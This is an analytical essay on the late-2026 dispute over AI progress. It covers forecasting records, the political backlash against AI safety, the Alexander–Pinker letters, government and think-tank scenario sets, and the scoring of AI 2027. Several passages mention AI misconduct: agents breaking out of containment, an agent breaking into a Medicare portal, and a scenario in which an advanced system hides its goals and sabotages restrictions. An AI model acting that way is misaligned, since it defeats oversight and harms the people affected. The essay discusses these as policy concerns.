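Agreement between opponents may show only that neither has a reason to question an assumption, even though people who disagree about so much seem unlikely to share a bias. On the pace of AI progress, they shared almost everyone's tendency to underestimate it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Those who had overestimated it were mainly the heads of AI companies, and they had done so only slightly.

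The failed forecast about discovery is a bigger problem for the normal-technology view, but less of one than it first appears, because Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on slow adoption rather than on weak AI. The October results fit that case so far. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, his account of the release, that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he was sure that some of the ideas would eventually have practical value.

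Their argument about adoption therefore still holds, but they had also endorsed a forecast about what AI could do, and it proved wrong years early. They, and anyone who relied on the forecast, should be less confident about what AI will be unable to do next.

Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics respond to every advance by setting a harder test. He recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both had happened by September 2026. His complaint is fair to anyone who once named those events as their own test, but less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose stated test was always AI's effect on the world outside the laboratory.

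METR's study also changed the views of some people outside the two teams. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within a year. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

The policy agreements did not depend on the failed forecast, and the argument against secrecy has become stronger. The best available evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is under way comes from a study that Anthropic allowed and then partly redacted, saying the details might help its competitors. As a result, outsiders cannot check the part that METR found most informative.

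Narayanan and Lifland's group may also be starting to agree about the danger of a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people. Narayanan thinks people must stay involved enough in AI research to remain in control, and that the closed loop is a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. Lifland and his colleagues consider the loop extremely dangerous if companies enter it with misaligned AI. They expect companies to be able to close the loop in 2027, so they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Narayanan, however, saw nothing in Anthropic's chart to suggest that an intelligence explosion was close.

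## How politics, money and media shape the dispute

Few people can check METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, and fewer will compare four models of research automation. Everyone else has to decide whom to believe, so much of the public argument is about the people making the arguments. Some people explain the impasse the same way, by pointing to careers and funding, group loyalty, media that reward extreme positions, or party politics.

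### The backlash of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts of 8 September had 173 million views by the 25th. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development.

Opponents of a slowdown attacked effective altruism (EA), a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that President Trump had told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme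 campaign*, reported that the administration was portraying effective altruists as the enemy.

The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump began to circulate in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The adviser also listed veganism, abortion and rights for "digital minds", but didn't directly tie any of them to Amodei. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, deny being effective altruists.

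Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, investigated where the attacks came from. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identify dozens of accounts pushing the attacks, and sort their posts into nine themes. Some accounts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, or argued that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. People had long made all these arguments, but each became much more frequent straight after Coxon resigned.

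Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its campaign groups. He also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who think safety fears are industry hype.

Johnston's data show who took part, but not how much of the backlash the industry caused. He was looking for accounts that promoted the attacks, so his sample poorly represents everyone else who joined in. Someone may have organised the sudden jump, or a great many people may have disliked the same viral thread. Running the same analysis on accounts that defend AI safety would help distinguish these explanations, because they presumably posted more that week too. Johnston also has a side in the dispute, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises. He accepts that well-funded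 safety groups deserve scepticism as well.

### What each side alleges about the other's money

The charges predate 2026. In October 2025, Zeff reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) that David Sacks, then at the White House, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI had separately accused certain safety advocates of serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

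| Who makes the allegation | What they allege | Their own interest |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | EA-linked groups form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation | Invests in technology and advises Trump |
| Jason Kwon | Some safety groups are not as public-spirited as they appear | Is a senior executive of a company those groups criticise |
| The author of the White House memo | Anthropic's leaders helped build the EA network | Works for a president who opposes a slowdown |
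| A Democratic donor quoted by Curi and Caputo | What effective altruists claim about AI safety is worthless | Has invested in an AI company |
| Johnston | Industry insiders and their political groups drive much of the backlash | Campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies |

Both sides of the dispute have financial backing. Scribner writes that EA-linked groups have spent money on AI safety for years, and that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy also funded the eight-week forecasting experiment. On the other side, according to Johnston, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm funds some of the political groups whose accounts joined the backlash.

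Money can affect a debate in at least two ways. A person whose salary depends on a belief has a reason not to question it. A funder can also hire people who already hold a belief and give them a larger audience, which doesn't require anyone to be insincere. Where people work does not show which effect is present, because people frightened of AI will look for jobs in AI safety and people excited about it will look for jobs at start-ups.

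Self-interest can also be used to explain opposite actions. Critics accuse Amodei of using warnings to entrench Anthropic's power. If he had kept quiet while his company prepared to sell shares, the same critics could have accused him of hiding the danger from investors. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* points out that the people who warn about AI come from many countries and disciplines and have very different financial stakes in it. A single motive is unlikely to explain all of their warnings.

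A better test is to look at people with little to gain. Most superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no career in AI to protect, and they were still far less worried about extinction than the AI experts. So people can be sceptical without industry money. This doesn't show that the experts were unbiased, since some of them did have careers at stake. If someone proved that a grant had shaped an expert's opinion, we would have reason to trust that expert less, but we still wouldn't know how dangerous AI is.

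### Loyalty to a group

The attacks on effective altruism tie a claim about AI to people the audience may dislike. The movement's makeup makes it an easy target. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. A conservative who hears that AI safety is the movement's cause has a reason to dismiss it before hearing the argument. Loyalty can also keep members of a group from voicing doubts if each assumes that nobody else has any.

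Vocabulary can show which group someone belongs to. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, divides the debate into doomsayers, who describe AI's dangers in terms of safety; reformers, who describe them in terms of ethics or integrity; and warriors, who describe them in terms of national security. The essay treats the debate as partly a contest over power and resources. That is plausible, but word choice is weak evidence of motive, because people who worry about discrimination would talk about ethics whether or not they wanted power.

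There is better evidence that people's views depend on those of their peers. Both groups in the eight-week experiment expected to learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. The forecasts can't show how much of this dependence is loyalty. To find out, researchers would have to follow people from before they joined a group and see whether their views changed afterwards.

The attacks on METR may do more lasting damage than the jokes about shrimp welfare. Sceptics and concerned forecasters had agreed that a finding by METR or a similar organisation would be one of the few good reasons to revise their views. If half the public comes to see METR as partisan, its findings can no longer serve as shared evidence, however careful its measurements are.

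### Media that reward a fight

Editors, podcasters and social networks compete for attention, and a confident prediction of doom, or mockery of one, attracts more of it than "probably not, but I'm unsure". People with moderate views then get less airtime, or learn to sound more extreme. Coxon's 173 million views fit this account. A gathering that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described in April also fits. Safety advocates in the San Francisco Bay Area heard a panel there on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe.

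Some people who work on AI policy had warned against building a mass movement. Shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book for general readers, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would make the policy debate worse because its founders would not be able to control it. The backlash seems to support his argument. But the same burst of attention also drew lawmakers of both parties to the subject, which years of quieter work had not done.

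#### A worked example: Alexander and Pinker

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. He was angry about Pinker's social media posts and accused him of spreading personal attacks on people who worry about AI, such as the suggestion that they are afraid only because they are men.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, refused six days later. He argued that staged debates reduce a complicated question to two sides, favour clever put-downs, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. The only one he had taken part in began with Malcolm Gladwell calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much. He denied insulting Alexander but stood by calling most extinction scenarios preposterous. He also asked why Alexander wanted to bet on winning over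 an audience when they could bet on predictions that could be checked against events.

By then, podcasters and debating societies had sent Alexander many offers to host a debate. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed on 6 October that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing was dishonourable and would have enjoyed reading it back to him on stage. He then addressed the four arguments in Pinker's letter.

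Pinker's first argument was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing from animals to people to superintelligence. Any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his case doesn't require a deeper theory of intelligence. In people, rats, primates and birds, individuals or species that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. AI models show the same pattern, since those that translate best also write the best sonnets. He reminded Pinker that in 2022 they had argued about whether larger models would manage sums that GPT-3 got wrong, such as two trophies plus one, and that Pinker had guessed they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially, and by 2026 an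 OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Alexander wrote that progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a good argument for any particular ceiling.

This is a strong answer to the claim that AI would soon stop improving, but a weaker one to the rest of Pinker's argument. A model that proves theorems but might fail to book a flight is good at some problems and not others, as Pinker described. Comparing generations of models also cannot show how far thinking can replace experiments, the question that divided the CSET workshop over what happens outside AI companies. And the lack of an argument for a ceiling near human level doesn't show that no such ceiling exists.

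Pinker's next reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), appeared on 23 November and takes 52 minutes to read, compared with eight for his first. He opens with a heading that quotes Alexander's taunt ("Really? Really?"). He then retells the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and points out that the forecast's most likely year was about six weeks away.

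Readers could follow the later arguments in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody that awards points to each man in Rand's voice. Pinker dismissed estimates of the chance of extinction as "moods with decimal points", while Alexander defended the practice of estimating. Pinker also thought that AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity would protect us, but Alexander expected people to hand over control. On that point they had answered each other, but they made opposite forecasts of human behaviour and had no agreed way to test them.

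Robbins also noticed how much Pinker and Alexander agreed on, though little of that agreement showed in the posts on X. Both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, but Pinker prefers remedies such as liability for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Alexander would also accept a permanent ban on AI smarter than people if alignment research fell short.

Writing letters improved the argument, since a live audience would have had no patience for a discussion of rat intelligence. But it didn't end the disagreement, and an earlier exchange suggests that a change of format couldn't have. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* mentions that Pinker, Alexander and several others discussed GPT-3 by email in 2022. Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders, and Alexander's by its abilities. Media can make opponents ruder and exaggerate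 the distance between them, but Pinker and Alexander already disagreed in private. On 27 November, Pinker discussed his doubts about superintelligence and extinction estimates in a podcast episode that Shermer (2026) called *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

### Parties, voters and the midterms

When a president calls a danger a hoax, he gives his supporters a reason to doubt it and his opponents a reason to believe it. Climate change and COVID-19 both became partisan, and many people in AI policy fear that AI will too. According to Forlini, the administration holds its position because it fears losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market, which AI companies have pushed up.

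Not all Republicans have followed. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf interviewed Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas. She opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because it would have undone a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) reported that Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, had become chair of Humans First, a conservative group opposed to AI. The newspaper is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, so it too has an interest in the industry's troubles.

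Voters also seem less divided than Washington. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That poll predates the backlash, and it didn't measure fear of extinction. Forlini cites a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. If Democrats and people who lean towards them are about half the public, then even if all of them agreed, about a quarter of everyone else must have agreed too. The fear is not confined to one party, though it could be much more common in one than the other. Respondents could also have taken "moderate" to mean anything from 1% to 30%.

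Hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, according to Forlini. If so, the attacks failed to win over the public, but nobody knows what people would have thought without them. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the previous year. Coxon's warning, the company leaders' statements and the attacks all came within a few days of each other, so the polls can't separate their effects.

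The attacks came during the midterm election campaign. Curi and Caputo reported that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but voters were choosing between parties on many issues, so the result doesn't show how they judged the argument about AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare races where candidates campaigned on it with otherwise similar races where they didn't.

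### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics who focus on AI's present harms object to where both money and attention go. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores aviation engineers and pays bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and attack people with drones. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that AI companies' fixation on a "machine god" makes ordinary dangers worse. His example is an OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal.

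Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its existing harms, such as discrimination, or its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about each kind of risk.

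Headlines about AI catastrophe made study participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry, but they didn't test Greenwood's complaint, which is about money. Even if people can worry about two things at once, a foundation can spend each grant only once, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Reading a few headlines is also much milder than years of coverage. To test whether talk of extinction diverts these resources, researchers would need to track budgets, hearings and new jobs, and estimate what they would have been without it.

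Bristow and colleagues argue in their 2024 conference paper *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" communities share more goodwill and more goals than their stereotypes suggest, and that people's opinions are too varied to fit two camps. Korman's own example supports them, because a security engineer and someone worried about losing control of AI would both want to know why the agent broke in. Bristow and colleagues worry more about sorting, in which opinions that could vary separately come to line up with opposing groups. Sorting makes opponents easier to stereotype and leaves fewer people who can explain each group to the other.

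They make five proposals:

- Build institutions that cover both sets of concerns, with different teams responsible for each.
- Bring people from many disciplines and backgrounds into joint projects.
- Test disputed claims with evidence where possible.
- Be a "surprising validator", someone who admits in public when the other side is right.
- Where appropriate, let the public contribute to decisions about how companies design and train AI.

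Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that testing can at least narrow a dispute about motives. The other proposals have less evidence behind them, and separate teams in one institution could still fight over its budget. Surprising validators are probably the quickest to find, but they are open to the same suspicion as everyone else. Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who wants AI regulated, looks like an ideal one, but The New York Times also reported that Humans First grew out of the Center for AI Safety, which has had ties to effective altruism. An opponent who learns this can dismiss her as part of the network she seemed independent of.

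## Sets of scenarios as a shared starting point

People who distrust each other's forecasts can still agree on what a particular future would involve. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own development can work out what would happen to jobs, hospitals and armies if it did, and someone who expects this next year can do the same for a slowdown. Scenario planning builds on this by having a group write several contrasting accounts of the future, often without saying how likely each one is, and check how a policy would perform in each. People can then support a policy that works well in all of them without agreeing on which future is coming.

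The oil company Shell uses scenarios to think about energy, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses them for the climate. Two organisations have produced detailed sets for AI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in *The future of AI* in July 2025. Britain's Government Office for Science updated a set it first drew up in 2023 in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

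### From 25 drivers to five scenarios

CFG began by listing 25 drivers, factors that could change major decisions about AI, and kept nine. It dropped a public backlash and a global recession because it saw them mainly as causes of other drivers on the list, and job losses because it saw them mainly as an effect. It wanted each remaining driver to add something the others did not.

CFG then turned each driver into a yes-or-no question with a precise threshold. For instance, AI research counts as automated if AI can make the whole process at least three times faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which would still count as a "no". Other questions were whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement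 to restrict the most advanced AI.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. CFG narrowed these down by looking for pairs and triplets of answers that seemed implausible together. For example, it thought America and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could automate research. Ruling out a single pair like this eliminates 128 sets, a quarter of the total.

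CFG excluded some combinations because they contradict themselves. For example, an American company cannot be at least a year ahead of every competitor and also less than a year ahead of its main Chinese competitor. CFG excluded others for practical reasons. It left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, though it did not consider such futures unlikely. The number of scenarios that end badly therefore does not indicate how likely a bad ending is.

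CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year and showed them to 20 experts, none with direct ties to industry. It ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates:

- **Plateau:** AI runs short of good training data and settles into useful but narrow applications.
- **Big AI:** A few companies sell capable AI agents and gain great power over everyone else.
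- **Diplomacy:** A serious incident interrupts rapid progress, and countries try to control what follows.
- **Arms Race:** America and China compete through large state-backed projects.
- **Take-off:** Automated research leads quickly to superintelligence.

The double endings let CFG record a disagreement without resolving it. CFG first assumed an arms race would lead to acute conflict. After reviewers suggested the rivals might instead settle into a long stand-off, CFG wrote both versions.

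The two Plateau endings both begin in 2027, when a company starts an enormous training run as a last attempt at a breakthrough. In one, the results disappoint, investors leave, and cheap AI spreads quietly into everyday life. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. Someone soon removes its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments. A reader who expects AI to level off could find the second ending more useful than another argument about superintelligence.

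### Britain's six drivers

The British set has fewer drivers but a finer scale for scoring them. In 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, the Government Office for Science chose five drivers and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 update, the office separated job losses from adoption, which made six drivers, and rewrote all the scenarios. The office scores each driver from 1 to 5.

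| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high distribution score means many companies and countries have access to leading AI, and a high security score means AI is safer. The scores are relative, so a capability score of 1 still means AI much better than that of mid-2026.

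The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, companies replace workers so quickly that only half of those displaced find another job. The comparison is helpful because people often argue as if AI capability decided everything else.

The slower scenarios are already out of date. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing novel insights, but AI made mathematical discoveries in September and October 2026, within four months of the scenarios' publication. At least in mathematics, the lowest level of AI capability in the scenarios needs to be raised.

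CFG and the British government designed their scenarios for different purposes. CFG offers policymakers, especially in the EU, varied starting points for discussion. In its scenarios, governments pass laws and form alliances as events unfold. The Government Office for Science wants a shared baseline, so that British departments plan for the same futures. Its scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, which makes them easier to use for testing a British policy but less realistic as stories.

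Neither set includes a scenario for the normal-technology view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI could become very capable while organisations take decades to adapt. In the British set, the only scenario with low adoption also has the lowest capability. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more use, and that this could be wrong. CFG left rapid uptake out of its nine drivers partly because it considered uptake highly dependent on what AI can do.

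That is a reasonable way to shorten a list, but whether adoption follows capability is one of the main things the two camps disagree about. A sixth British scenario, scoring 5 for capability and 1 for adoption, would fix the problem. The CSET workshop had already described such a future, in which AI takes over AI research while hospitals and factories change slowly. CFG's published list of reviewers includes Kokotajlo and Lifland but neither Narayanan nor Kapoor.

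People can also end up using only part of a shared set of scenarios. Britain's health department assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that a health service should plan for how to use advanced AI rather than debate whether it will exist. Those scenarios tested its plans most severely, but the department left out the two slow scenarios that many sceptics consider most likely.

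### One policy in five futures

The Government Office for Science tells departments to ask what would help or hinder a policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. It also suggests deciding what to measure to find out which scenario is unfolding. Compulsory reporting of AI use inside AI companies is a good example, because it is meant to warn governments of something they might otherwise miss.

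Suppose Britain required every company selling advanced AI there to report four times a year on how much of its research was done by AI, how much this sped up its progress, and any case in which AI had acted against instructions.

In **Slow Burn**, AI speeds up AI research but never takes it over. The reports would be dull, and companies would resent the paperwork after the market correction of 2028. But the reports would still reassure people who feared a hidden acceleration, and would give early notice if a new design ended the slowdown.

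The policy does worst in **Open Frontier**, where companies in many countries build leading models and anyone can download and alter some of the best. The most alarming incidents involve operators losing control of their systems, and almost anyone could be an operator. A rule that covered only AI companies would miss much of the danger, so the policy would have to extend to data centres, or to anyone running a powerful model.

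**Augmented Growth** is much easier. Several American companies lead, and Britain and its allies already share safety standards and could add reporting to them. But countries suspect each other of breaking those standards, so someone independent would have to check the figures.

In **Transformation Economy**, most users rely on systems from two American companies. Two reports are easy to read, but Britain depends on both companies and has little bargaining power. Britain would do better to secure the information through an agreement with the US government, or in its contracts with the companies, while it still had other suppliers.

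The warning would be most valuable in **Take-Off**, where automated research leads to rapid self-improvement, but only if it came before 2029. By then, a partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best systems, and the most advanced system hides its goals and sabotages work that might restrict it. A company could therefore report in good faith and still be wrong, so inspectors would need to test the systems themselves.

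Reporting is worth having in at least four of the five futures, but this exercise wasn't needed to establish agreement on that, since the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams already wanted more openness. The scenarios are more useful for finding where a popular idea would fail, and some of the fixes help in more than one scenario. Independent checks help in both Augmented Growth and Take-Off, so someone who thinks Take-Off is absurd still has a reason to support them. Early agreements with the United States help in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

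A strict limit on the computing power used to train AI would be harder to agree on. It might prevent a disaster in Take-Off, but in Slow Burn it would hold back a technology that was causing little trouble. Its supporters and opponents would have to return to debating which future is more likely.

### How *AI 2027* has scored

*AI 2027* follows one path in detail. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. After finishing the ending in which AI escapes control, they added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They also promised prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A single story is less useful than a set for comparing futures, but people can check its dated predictions.

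The best-known score is Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the story's pace. They compared how fast each of 15 measurable quantities had changed with its pace in the story. Nearly half of these quantities concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to keep it from dominating. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

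The individual results varied more. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. But in the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score that Lifland and Kokotajlo counted was 74.5%, an increase of less than a fifth of the predicted rise. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace of one curve from their forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

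People can also read the same result differently. The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* called a SWE-bench score of 82% at the end of September 2025 remarkably close to the prediction. But the score was three points short and about a month late, which is a substantial delay for a forecast made only four months ahead.

The forecasters use their score to adjust their dates. At 65% of the story's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If growth in computing power and research staff also slowed as they expected, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

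In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at 70–90%. Part of the increase may be because they no longer scored the oldest predictions, including the one about SWE-bench. They said their biggest error was about how much AI mattered to the public. They had also expected the Chinese government to bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened.

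A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that 65% was too flattering because it mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centres. The most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, which scored only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the low figure was mainly due to a mistaken starting point. Suppose the story predicted that AI's speed-up would rise from 1.3 to 1.5, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. It would have grown by the predicted amount, but someone measuring from the story's starting point would see no progress. Kokotajlo's reply is a good defence of the predicted rate of change, but in making it he concedes that AI had been helping researchers less than the forecasters believed.

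Other checks used different measures. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent check from April 2026, counted 27 of 53 predictions as true, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were only starting to emerge, and nine could not be tested yet. Some dangers had come early. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a comparable system does so in the story.

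MIT Technology Review made its own check of AI 2027 in December. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026), the magazine found the story largely right about AI companies' revenue, spending on data centres, and AI's coding and hacking abilities, but wrong to predict a 30% rise in the stock market and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute told the magazine that predictions about AI models had been good but those about their social and economic effects had been wrong.

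That pattern fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect capability to advance faster than its effects. But even perfectly accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 would be weak evidence about what happens next. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which life carries on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI then takes over most white-collar work in a short time. METR's study of Anthropic is more relevant to the second story than the accuracy of those early predictions. Later predictions may be harder to check. Newsroom America reports the magazine's concern that AI companies could start keeping their best models for internal use. Compulsory reporting would help with that too.

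### Objections to scenarios

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. If each of the 53 predictions in the tracker had a 95% chance of coming true, and they were independent, the chance of all 53 coming true would be about 7%. In practice the predictions are linked, so the chance would be higher than that, but still far lower than the chance of any one coming true.

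Kokotajlo and his co-authors had a related problem, and seven months after publication they added a note so that readers would not think the team knew when AGI would arrive. But a vaguer prediction, such as that AI would "improve considerably", would have been impossible to score. A set of five scenarios offers some protection against treating one as a forecast, because a reader who finds one future gripping has to consider four others. This works less well if one is much more dramatic than the rest, and Take-Off may be the only British scenario that people remember.

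A different complaint about sets without probabilities is that they leave out what people disagree about, which is how likely each scenario is. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. The Government Office for Science also left them out. Neither set is entirely neutral, however. CFG says that futures without major disruption are unlikely, and the foreword to the British scenarios says that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030.

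For some policies, the omission does no harm. For others, people need only a rough probability. Imagine a safety measure that costs £1 billion in every slow future and saves £20 billion in Take-Off. If *p* is the chance of Take-Off, the measure is worth having when:

*20p > 1 − p*

This is true whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. Two people who put the chance at 10% and 60% should both support the measure, despite their large disagreement, while someone who puts it at 1% should oppose it. A set of scenarios can show a group which policies depend on such a threshold, but the group also needs an estimate of the probability to know which side of the threshold it is on. Some researchers have therefore asked expert panels to put probabilities on scenarios.

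Scenarios can also leave out how people react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts in which people gradually lose control of society to AI without much resistance. In the two he examines most closely, each harm makes the next one worse, and nothing counteracts them. He expects protest, political organisation and conflict to change how AI develops, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by the expectation that superintelligence is near.

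The events of September 2026 fit this idea well. One researcher's warning about the future led to a political fight within days.

The CFG and British sets, which Jedlička was not writing about, both contain more resistance than the accounts he criticises. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, which deters some organisations from using it. People also protest in Take-Off, but AI still spreads rapidly. CFG defined a public backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, and then left it out of the nine drivers that generated its scenarios. A movement in one important country could change a great deal without coming near that threshold.

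Including social reactions would make scenarios more complete, but probably not more accurate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have been worse at predicting politics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI turns out. Her example is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political ones mostly did not. This difficulty is a reason to write several versions of the public's response, as CFG did with the arms race, rather than leave it out.

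It is much less clear whether scenarios reduce disagreement. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its first set widely and regularly ask for it. That shows demand, but people can use the same document and still disagree. CFG asked its experts whether the scenarios were plausible and what was missing from them, which improves the text but doesn't measure its effect on readers.

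A direct test would recruit people from both camps and give each of them a set of scenarios, a single story like *AI 2027*, or an ordinary briefing of the same length. Researchers would record everyone's forecasts and preferred policies before and after. If the method works as intended, people who read the set of scenarios would move closer together on policy, even if their forecasts did not change. Those who read the single story might just come to think it more likely.

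## Conditional forecasts and if-then commitments

The CFG and British scenarios don't include probabilities, so two people who use them can still disagree about which future is coming and what would happen in it. Conditional forecasts separate those disputes. Forecasters estimate how likely a condition is, then say what they would expect if it came true and if it didn't.

Suppose three people forecast whether American unemployment will pass 10% by 2035 if AI can do most office work by then.

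| | Chance that AI can do the work | Chance of high unemployment if it can | Chance if it can't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 50% | 5% | 41% |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Chloe | 80% | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |

The last column follows from the other three. If *A* is the condition and *B* is the result:

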